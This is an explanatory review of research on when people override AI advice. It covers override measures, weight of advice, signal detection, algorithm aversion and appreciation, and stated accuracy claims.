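# How beliefs about AI competence shape whether people override its outputs

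## What does it mean to override an AI, and how is it measured?

To override an AI is to give a final answer that differs from the one it advised. For example, a person overrides an AI if it says a used car's price is reasonable and she marks the car as overpriced. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices in 16 used-car listings each. Participants saw the photographs, mileage and asking price from a German website, along with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI. They did not know whether the advice was right. Three car experts determined which prices were fair, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was wrong on one in four. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

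The same decision comes up wherever an AI advises and a person has the final say. Lawmakers often want this arrangement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that the European Union's AI Act explicitly calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. But this oversight can fail badly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented.

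People can seldom check every AI output from scratch, so they rely on their beliefs about the AI's competence. A change in those beliefs can help them identify wrong outputs, but it can also make them more or less willing to override outputs in general, including correct ones. These two effects look similar in many published results, and much of the work of measuring overrides is distinguishing them.

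### Belief, trust and reliance

A belief about competence is an estimate of how often the AI is right at some task, for instance four car prices out of five. Trust, in the definition most researchers borrow from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the AI's advice, whether she follows it or overrides it.

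Belief in an AI's competence, trust in it and reliance on it can easily differ. A buyer may believe that the AI prices cars better than she does, distrust it because a dealer pays for it, and follow it anyway because she wants to finish quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system regardless of how much they trust it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite two experiments that found such differences. In one, by Wiegmann and colleagues, people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. In the other, Schmitt and colleagues found that self-reported trust and behaviour differed so much that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Love and colleagues still treat how far a person moves towards advice as a behavioural measure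 of trust, which illustrates how loosely the field uses the word.

A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about overrides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI at the right moments. They kept 22 of 729 search results. They dropped several studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, without separating right advice from wrong.

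### The advice-taking experiment

Most of these studies use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. A trial has three steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants first read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then they saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

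*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that it differed from her first answer. The definition excludes cases where the two already matched, because her final answer then doesn't show whether she relied on the AI.

Researchers can change what participants believe about the adviser before the first trial or during the trials. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy, then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, with a description of how much testing and training lay behind it. Love and colleagues let participants learn from experience instead. Participants estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a display, saw a bot's estimate, revised their own, and then learned the true proportion,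 so over many trials they could judge both the bot and themselves.

In a common variant, the advice is on the screen from the start, as it was in the car study. People behave differently depending on whether they see the advice before or after making their own judgement. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) agreed with an AI more when they saw its findings immediately than when they first made a provisional reading, even when the AI was wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar effect among people judging the guilt of defendants: those who judged before seeing a wrong AI assessment were more accurate than those who judged after seeing it. But *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that experts who commit to an answer first make less use of the advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

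It is less clear which order leads to better final decisions. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment in which 130 people solved brain teasers, those who tried alone before turning to ChatGPT did better than those who had it throughout. The literature reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* includes a comparison that found no significant difference in accuracy, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the effect of order as not entirely clear. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a first answer, whereas search engines and writing tools show their output to people who have not yet thought about the question. Override rates are therefore probably higher in the laboratory than in ordinary use.

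Studies can also show advice only when participants ask for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In one experiment participants could ask for the model's answer, and in an otherwise identical one it appeared automatically. With no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses by a similar amount in both, from 32% to 2% when people had to ask and from 35% to 1% when they did not. An "I don't know" response is hard to classify as following or overriding the AI, because the person has neither accepted its answer nor given a different one.

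### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, almost every final answer differs from the advice at least slightly, and a plain count of overrides means little. Researchers then measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the buyer first values the car at €10,000, the AI estimates €14,000, and she settles on €11,000. She has moved €1,000 of the €4,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at €10,000, 0.5 if she had settled on €12,000, and 1 if she had settled on €14,000. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

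Love and colleagues put the typical average in such studies at about 0.3, which means people favour their own judgement. But this average can mislead, because a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated these responses in over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

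How an adviser is described affects how much weight people give the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, reports that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. The weight of advice doesn't measure whether they were right to move. The car buyer's weight of advice is 0.25 whatever the car is really worth. If it is worth €13,500, her revision cut her error from €3,500 to €2,500, but if it is worth €9,500, the same revision raised her error from €500 to €1,500.

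### The four outcomes

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, each trial ends in one of four ways. The percentages below come from Mishra and colleagues and are shares of all trials across the four versions of their display.

| | AI advice right (75%) | AI advice wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | Correct result: 54.2% | Over-reliance: 15.3% |
| Person overrides | Harmful override, or under-reliance: 20.8% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

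An overall override rate adds together the two cells of the bottom row, so it doesn't show how many of the overridden outputs were wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy possible at a given override rate. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions, a person who overrides 20 outputs answers all 100 correctly if those 20 were wrong, but only 60 if they were right.

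Studies that record a first answer can be stricter about what counts as reliance. Say the buyer thought the price reasonable, the AI agreed, and both were wrong. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed would call this over-reliance, because the buyer accepted a wrong output. Another ten use a newer scheme that leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing, so two papers can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the newer scheme, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. It measures how often people kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they switched when the AI was right.

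Berger and colleagues computed the conflict measures for ten datasets published between 2019 and 2024, on tasks from skin cancer to false news headlines. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it contradicted them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it contradicted them and was wrong. They mostly stayed with their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, so the 80% alone doesn't show good judgement.

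When there are more than two options, a corrective override can still produce a wrong answer, because recognising an error is a separate ability from knowing the correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical in which two people sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them recognise every error. Each person overrides every wrong output and accepts every correct one. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, and with the AI they reach 82% and 55%.

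### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, also offers a clear way to describe how accurately people override an AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing an AI. In this account, every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap because some errors look plausible and some right answers look odd. The person overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain level.

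Two quantities describe her. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average for right ones, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for detectors in general. At zero she cannot tell them apart at all. The threshold, written c, is how much suspicion she needs before she acts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for checking AI work. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and F the share of right outputs that she overrides:

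d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(12.5%) is −1.15. A higher c means more reluctance to override. Some papers, including one by Berger and colleagues, count followed outputs instead of overridden ones, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

Now take an AI that is right on 80 of 100 two-option cases, and three people who work with it.

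| | Right outputs overridden (of 80) | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Final score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 (12.5%) | 10 (50%) | 80 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Person B | 2 (2.5%) | 4 (20%) | 82 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| Person C | 26 (32.5%) | 15 (75%) | 69 | 1.13 | −0.11 |

Person A keeps 70 right answers and gains 10 by correcting errors, for a score of 80. Person C catches the most errors but has the lowest score, while Person B has the highest score despite letting 16 of the 20 errors through. C would look the most skilled in a study that used only corrective overrides as its measure, and B would in one that used only final scores. Yet their sensitivity is almost the same, about 1.1, and they differ in how willing they are to contradict the AI. If C came to believe that the AI was better than she had thought, she might start to behave like B, and her score would rise by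 13 points even though she was no better at spotting errors.

Changing a person's willingness to override improves results only up to a point. At this level of sensitivity, the best possible threshold yields about 82, because an override is worthwhile only when the output is more likely wrong than right, and few cases look that suspicious. A person with a d′ of 2 could reach about 89. The ranking also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless override, as it might with a tumour, C ranks best and B worst.

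The car study shows why the distinction matters. Final accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display, which gave only the AI's overall verdict, and 66.9% with the richest, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with an explanation. With the richest display, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Applying the formula to the pooled figures gives a d′ between 0.2 and 0.4 for every version of the display. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people simply agreed with the AI more, which raised accuracy because the AI was right on three listings in four, so following it every time would have scored 75%.

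The formulas assume bell curves of equal width and require a fair number of wrong outputs. A participant who sees four wrong outputs and overrides none has an H of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of outputs, which makes her H 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. One person's d′ from a short session is a rough estimate at best.

Guo and colleagues make a similar split without the bell curves, by measuring losses in points or money. They calculate the best score anyone could expect from the available information, and then the best score that could be expected by someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participant did but chooses the most promising cases for doing so. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second score and the participant's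 own is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

### Following a wrong answer for good reasons

Most studies judge over-reliance only by how the decision turned out, so the term doesn't necessarily describe a fault. Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcome. Suppose a person is right on 60% of some kind of case and the AI on 99.999%. If she is unsure, she should follow the AI, and that is still good policy on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Or suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and get the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. That standard makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart.

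They would rather grade the person's strategy, which should be to follow the AI where it can be expected to do better than the person and to override it elsewhere. Experienced photographers do this with automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but goes wrong in snow, so they override it when they see snow. Someone who cannot recognise any cases where the AI is likely to do worse than she would can do no better than to follow it every time. In the example of the 100 cases, she would over-rely on the AI 20 times and score 80, the same as Person A, who over-relies half as often.

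Marcoccia and colleagues grant that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions that the model got wrong to prevent anyone from explaining people's reliance on it as sensible delegation. This only partly rules out that explanation, because participants with good experience of chatbots had some reason to expect a good answer. The effect of payments is better evidence that at least some of the reliance was a habit, which people dropped once mistakes cost them money. When right answers earned a little money and wrong ones lost some, participants who could ask for advice did so on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and got 16% right instead of 11%, although the advice was no better. The payments did not improve the accuracy of people without an AI.

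Grading the strategy is also difficult because a person acts on what she believes the odds are. Fok and Weld concede that results may suffer if she misjudges her accuracy relative to the AI's. Suppose a buyer believes the AI is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 60% of the time. She will follow it for reasons that seem good to her, but she will be wrong 40% of the time instead of the 5% she expects.

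## Do people distrust algorithms or prefer them to human advisers?

Much of the early evidence on how well people judge odds comes from comparing them with statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas outperformed people by an average of 10%, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The formulas could be very crude. In *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Dietvorst describes one that the psychologist Robyn Dawes built for university admissions. It took an equally weighted average of four or five variables, such as grades and test scores, and predicted students' performance much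 better than admissions experts did.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea that people distrust algorithms to Meehl's book, which described experts who doubted that a formula could beat them. Similar anecdotes circulated for decades before anyone ran experiments, and the early results conflicted. People imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. But people working on logic problems were more inclined to agree with an argument if its source was an "expert system" and not another person.

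### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst and his colleagues suspected that experience explained the difference. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They received application data on real past students, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted each student's later percentile rank among classmates. The researchers told them that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

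Three of four randomly assigned groups first went through a practice stage covering 15 students. One group made forecasts and learned the true results, another saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, and the third did both. Participants in all four groups then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

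People who had seen the model perform chose it much less often. Dietvorst and colleagues' test statistics correspond to a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between participants who had seen both sets of forecasts and those who had never seen the model's. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

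The effect also appeared when the model's advantage was much larger. In two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The same comparison gives gaps of roughly 13 and 16 points. In another study, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study, and the gap was roughly 24 points. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in the smaller airline study that difference could have been due to chance.

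The figures from the first study don't support the obvious explanation that the errors gave people too low an opinion of the model. A bonus of $1.78 for ten forecasts means the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time, and the participants' $1.38 means they did so about 14% of the time.

| | Believed hit rate of the model | Believed hit rate of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| No practice stage | 47% | 37% |
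| Saw both sets of forecasts | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate, but their choices got worse. They still thought the model was slightly better than them, yet most of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human.

One possible reason is that people expect a person to improve and a formula to stay as it is. Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that anyone who thinks an algorithm applies simple, fixed rules may take an error as proof that the rules are bad, whereas a person's error leaves room for improvement. This reasoning is sensible in general, but it was wrong in a study in which all 206 participants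 saw both sets of forecasts. The participants' average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards.

Dietvorst later developed a different explanation with Soaham Bharti. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they argue that people will gamble on exceptional accuracy, and prefer human forecasts because these vary more and so offer a better chance of a very good result. This does not fit easily with the airline studies, where participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Chicago Booth also describes a related experiment that suggests a simpler version of the explanation. Participants who had learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even when they believed it would do better. They judged the algorithm against that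 goal, when they should have compared it with their own forecasting.

Participants in these experiments decided once whether to rely on the model for all the later forecasts. They could not accept its forecast for one student and reject it for the next, so the experiments measured how willing people were to rely on the model, but not whether they could spot its bad forecasts.

### The same advice under two labels

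Logg and her co-authors asked whether people discount an algorithm's advice more than a person's. They gave everyone in an experiment the same number as advice, varied only whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person, and compared how much weight people gave it.

| Experiment | What participants estimated | The human adviser | Weight when labelled human | Weight when labelled "algorithm" |
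|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (202 people) | A man's weight from a photograph | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B (215 people) | Songs' positions in the next chart | Combined forecasts of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C (286 people) | How much one stranger would like another on a date | 48 people in another study | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2 (102 people) | The same man's weight | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

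The "algorithm" in the first three experiments was the average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as advice from an algorithm or from people. In all three, participants gave the number more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm, even when the question was whether two people would enjoy dinner together. In Experiment 1D, 119 researchers who study judgement and decision-making predicted the outcome of this dating experiment. On average, they expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it got about 0.12 less.

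In Experiment 2, another 52 participants chose their adviser before seeing any advice, and three quarters picked the algorithm over another participant. They therefore preferred the algorithm even in a direct comparison, which had been one possible reason why earlier studies found aversion.

People's preference for a model over a human forecaster was weaker when the human was themselves. In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 studies, without the practice stage, and asked 403 people whose forecast should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both versions (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale). People chose it less often over their own forecast because they had more confidence in themselves (2.86)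 than in a stranger (2.53).

The other condition was professional experience. Experiment 4 compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security and made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

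Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' resistance made them less accurate. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three events, and the advice about one of them was very poor. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. On the researchers' error score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.5, that advice scored 1.55, so professionals were right to ignore it.

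In the photograph task, by contrast, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so almost anyone who moved their estimate towards the advice became more accurate. Participants who relied more on the algorithm therefore did better, but they might have relied on it just as much if its advice had been 40 pounds off.

### How the two results fit together

The two papers' findings agree where they overlap, despite their opposite titles. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were about evenly split. None of the experiments on algorithm appreciation showed participants how an algorithm had performed. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when its finding is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err.

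Whether people have seen the algorithm make errors is the best-supported of the differences, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see errors or not. But seeing errors doesn't always produce aversion. In a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred the expert system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

People's choices also depend on whom the algorithm is compared with, as the drop from 88% to 66% shows. In their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that fewer people chose the model when they were paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth than when the target was five percentiles or the bonus depended on average error. The easier target raised people's confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model. People can therefore become more willing to override an algorithm without thinking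 any worse of it.

Whether people appear to distrust algorithms also depends on how trust is measured. Someone who moves 45% of the way from her own estimate towards an algorithm's, but only 30% of the way towards another person's, trusts the algorithm more than other people and herself more than either. She would appear to appreciate algorithms in an experiment that compares those two shifts, but might well appear averse to them in one that makes her choose between the algorithm's forecast and her own.

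A person who works with an AI usually has a view of her own and has seen the AI make mistakes, so her situation is closer to the conditions that produced aversion. Unlike the participants in the 2015 studies, she can decide in each case whether to follow the AI. That freedom may reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

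### Unequal advisers

Many comparisons between human and machine advice also change how competent the adviser seems. The study of imagined patients compared a doctor, who has medical training, with a computer the patient knew nothing about. Logg and colleagues object that nobody knows how much weight a patient should give a single expert, so preferring the doctor need not be a mistake.

The same objection applies, in the other direction, to some of their own experiments. The human adviser in Experiment 2 was another participant with no known skill at guessing weights. The human in Experiment 3 was also an ordinary participant, while experienced transportation analysts had developed the "sophisticated" model. Participants could have chosen that model without any fondness for machines, simply because they believed that analysts with data would beat a stranger without them. The first three experiments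 are fairer because the human advice came from a group, but participants may still have imagined that an "algorithm" had better information than a few hundred amateurs.

A further experiment with 671 people dealt with this by describing both sources precisely. The human advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should on average have moved halfway towards the one person's guess and all the way to the average of 314 guesses. They moved 24% of the way towards the person and 34% of the way towards the algorithm. They therefore preferred the algorithm but still relied on it too little, falling 66 percentage points short of the best response to its advice, compared with 26 for the person's.

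"Aversion" and "appreciation" are poor guides to whether people use advice well, because both words describe how people treat an algorithm relative to a person. People who show either pattern may give the algorithm too much weight or too little. For example, someone who gives a friend's advice a weight of 0.6 and a bad algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 is averse to the algorithm but still over-relies on it.

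### Averages across studies

In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with over 119,000 people and found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI in place of a human. Their measure of acceptance includes attitudes, such as feeling comfortable with an AI, as well as decisions to use one, so the result is weak evidence about whether people override AI.

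A small average can also hide large effects in both directions. Li and colleagues tried to explain the variation by features of the AI, the task and the user. They mention a larger meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues that explains it by how capable people think the AI is and how much they think the task needs personal treatment. The experiments above suggest that results vary with whether participants saw errors and whether the AI was compared with a stranger, a doctor or the participants themselves, so the average depends heavily on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run.

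Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on interventions to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23. If this is read as a difference in standard deviations, the average person after an intervention would be about as favourable to the algorithm as someone at the 59th percentile without it. Interventions that changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55, or about the 71st percentile. The two interventions that the paper singles out for future tests are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

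Neither of these helps people recognise a wrong output. The number of satisfied users is the same whether a given forecast is good or bad, so if it affects people at all, it should make them less willing to override either kind. This helps when the algorithm forecasts much better than they do, as it did in the 2015 studies. With a worse algorithm, the same intervention would do harm, but it would still look like a success because aversion scores would fall.

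### Belief or distaste?

People might reject an algorithm because they think it less able than a human, or because they dislike relying on one whatever its ability. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, a working paper from the University of Cyprus, offers a way to separate the two. In her model, someone evaluates an answer using both what she can see of its quality and what she already believes about whoever produced it. Her bias in favour of humans is then

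bias = w × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of a person's judgement that rests on prior belief. It falls as the answer becomes easier to check. If she rates human experts ten points above chatbots for quality and w is 0.5, she will rate a human's answer five points above an identical answer from a chatbot. If she can check the answer completely, w is 0 and this gap disappears, so any remaining bias must be distaste.

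Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each saw five answers to multiple-choice questions about economics and judged whether each was correct, earning £0.50 per accurate judgement. Some participants got questions with a definite solution, such as what a 24% tax does to the price of apples. Others got questions that called for judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would relieve a housing shortage. Everyone given the same set of questions saw the same answers, but some were told that the answers came from academic economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and some were told nothing about the source. The chatbots included ChatGPT-3, Google Bard and Claude, so some of the answers came from systems that were already old.

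She scored each person as the number of answers judged correct minus the number judged incorrect, on a scale from −5 to 5. The economists scored 0.26 higher than the chatbots on the judgement questions and 0.12 lower on the questions with definite solutions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no bias for the model to explain.

In this experiment, unlike the earlier ones, the human advisers were experts and the participants had not given answers of their own for the chatbots to contradict. Participants also did not learn how either source had performed. Given the evidence from 2015 and 2019, strong aversion to the chatbots would be surprising under these conditions, although the comparison with experts might have produced some.

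The study is weak evidence that no bias exists at all. Antoniou calculates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the judgement questions. Her equivalence test treated any difference of less than 1.5 points as negligible. Changing one verdict from incorrect to correct moves the score by two points, so the test could miss a bias that changed the verdict on nearly one answer in seven.

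Whether a source was named mattered more than which source it was. On the questions with definite solutions, answers scored about one point higher when participants believed they came from economists (1.04) or chatbots (1.16) than when no source was given, equivalent to every two people accepting one more answer between them. Two of the five answers were wrong, but all five carried the same label, so participants could not use it to identify the wrong ones.

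## Do claims about an AI's competence make people override it less?

A claim such as "this model is 90% accurate" applies equally to an AI's right and wrong answers, as the labels in Antoniou's experiment did. It may lead people to override the AI less often, but it doesn't help them decide which outputs to override.

To test whether claims about an AI's competence make people override it less, researchers have to give everyone the same advice and change only how they describe the AI. Otherwise, people who follow an accurate AI more than an inaccurate one may have noticed that its answers look better.

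### Stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports such an experiment with 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. For each of 40 pairs of people who had met at a speed-dating event, participants read about the two people and predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

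The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy. They told others that it had made correct predictions for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large set of earlier data, and reminded them of this with every prediction. All four claims were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies on past data that made identical predictions for the 40 couples.

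One study counted how often participants switched to the model's answer after their own first answer contradicted it. Participants who kept their own answer were counted as overriding the model. People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than the rest. Those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no accuracy claim. The claims explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

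A high stated accuracy makes people override a model less. But the measure behind this finding counts switches to right and wrong predictions together, so it doesn't show how well people judge when to override.

The same claim can raise or lower people's accuracy, depending on how accurate the model is. Suppose a participant working alone is right about 60 of 100 couples, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right about 80, the two will disagree about 44 couples, and the model will be right about 32 of those. Now suppose a claim of 90% accuracy leads her to switch to the model's answer in half of the disagreements instead of 30% of them, and that she picks these cases at random, so she is no better at recognising the model's errors. Her score rises from 66 to 70. If the model is right about only 55 couples, they will disagree about 49, and the model will be right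 about 22 of those. The same change in her behaviour then lowers her score from 58.5 to 57.5.

Halfway through the experiment, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Claims about the model's competence still affected how often people switched after that, but they explained only about 1.4% of the variation. In two further experiments, Yin and her colleagues varied the model's accuracy in the first half.

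| Participants | Claims compared | Model's record on the first 20 couples | Did the claim still affect switching after people saw the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 (in two groups) | 60% and 90% | 100% | Yes |
| | 60% and 90% | 55% | No detectable effect |
| 1,042 | 50% and 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, whatever the record |

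It is sometimes sensible to keep believing a claim about a model's accuracy after seeing the model do worse. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 couples right about 13% of the time, so a record of 80% doesn't refute a claim of 90%. A record of 55% does, at least for couples like these, because such a model would get 11 or fewer right only about once in 17,000 sets of 20. Yet among people who saw a record of 55%, those who had read "90%" still followed the model more than those who had read "50%". Yin and colleagues found no such effect with claims of 60% and 90%, and suspect that the gap between the two was too small to detect. If so, a claim can keep influencing people after they have seen good evidence against it.

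People may also trust a model more when they are given any accuracy figure, even a low one. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested accuracy claims about a model that helped people detect deception. Compared with a claim of 87%, lower claims only slightly reduced people's trust in the model's predictions and their own accuracy. Even a claim of 50% produced more trust than no claim. That figure should have given people no reason to follow the model, because guessing between two equally likely answers is also right about half the time. In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, claims of 60% and 70% had no more effect than no claim. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise people's trust in a model. People trusted its right predictions more than its wrong ones, so they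 had some ability to tell them apart.

*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people received identical advice labelled as human or algorithmic. The researchers varied whether and how they presented the adviser's past performance. People generally gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that people take less algorithmic advice when it demands more mental effort. A detailed performance record could therefore make people rely on an AI less, even if the record is good, because it takes effort to read.

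Evidence of superior performance doesn't always persuade people. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes conflicting earlier studies. Castelo and colleagues found that people were more inclined to use an algorithm's advice when they knew how well it performed, but Longoni and colleagues found that people were averse to a medical algorithm even when told it outperformed humans. Mahmud and colleagues then gave 327 people a written scenario with a prediction task and told some of them about the algorithm's performance. General familiarity with algorithms was associated with greater trust, and performance information strengthened this link. Such information may mean more to people who already have some idea of what algorithms can do. This result concerns trust, so it doesn't show whether people would override the algorithm less.

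### Describing the human or the machine as the expert

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that in earlier experiments the human adviser was usually an expert when people preferred the human, and just another participant when they preferred the algorithm. Bigman and Gray had even reversed people's usual preference for human moral judgement by describing a doctor as 75% successful and a computer system as 95% successful. That study measured attitudes, so Hou and Jung tested whether descriptions alone could also reverse whose advice people used more.

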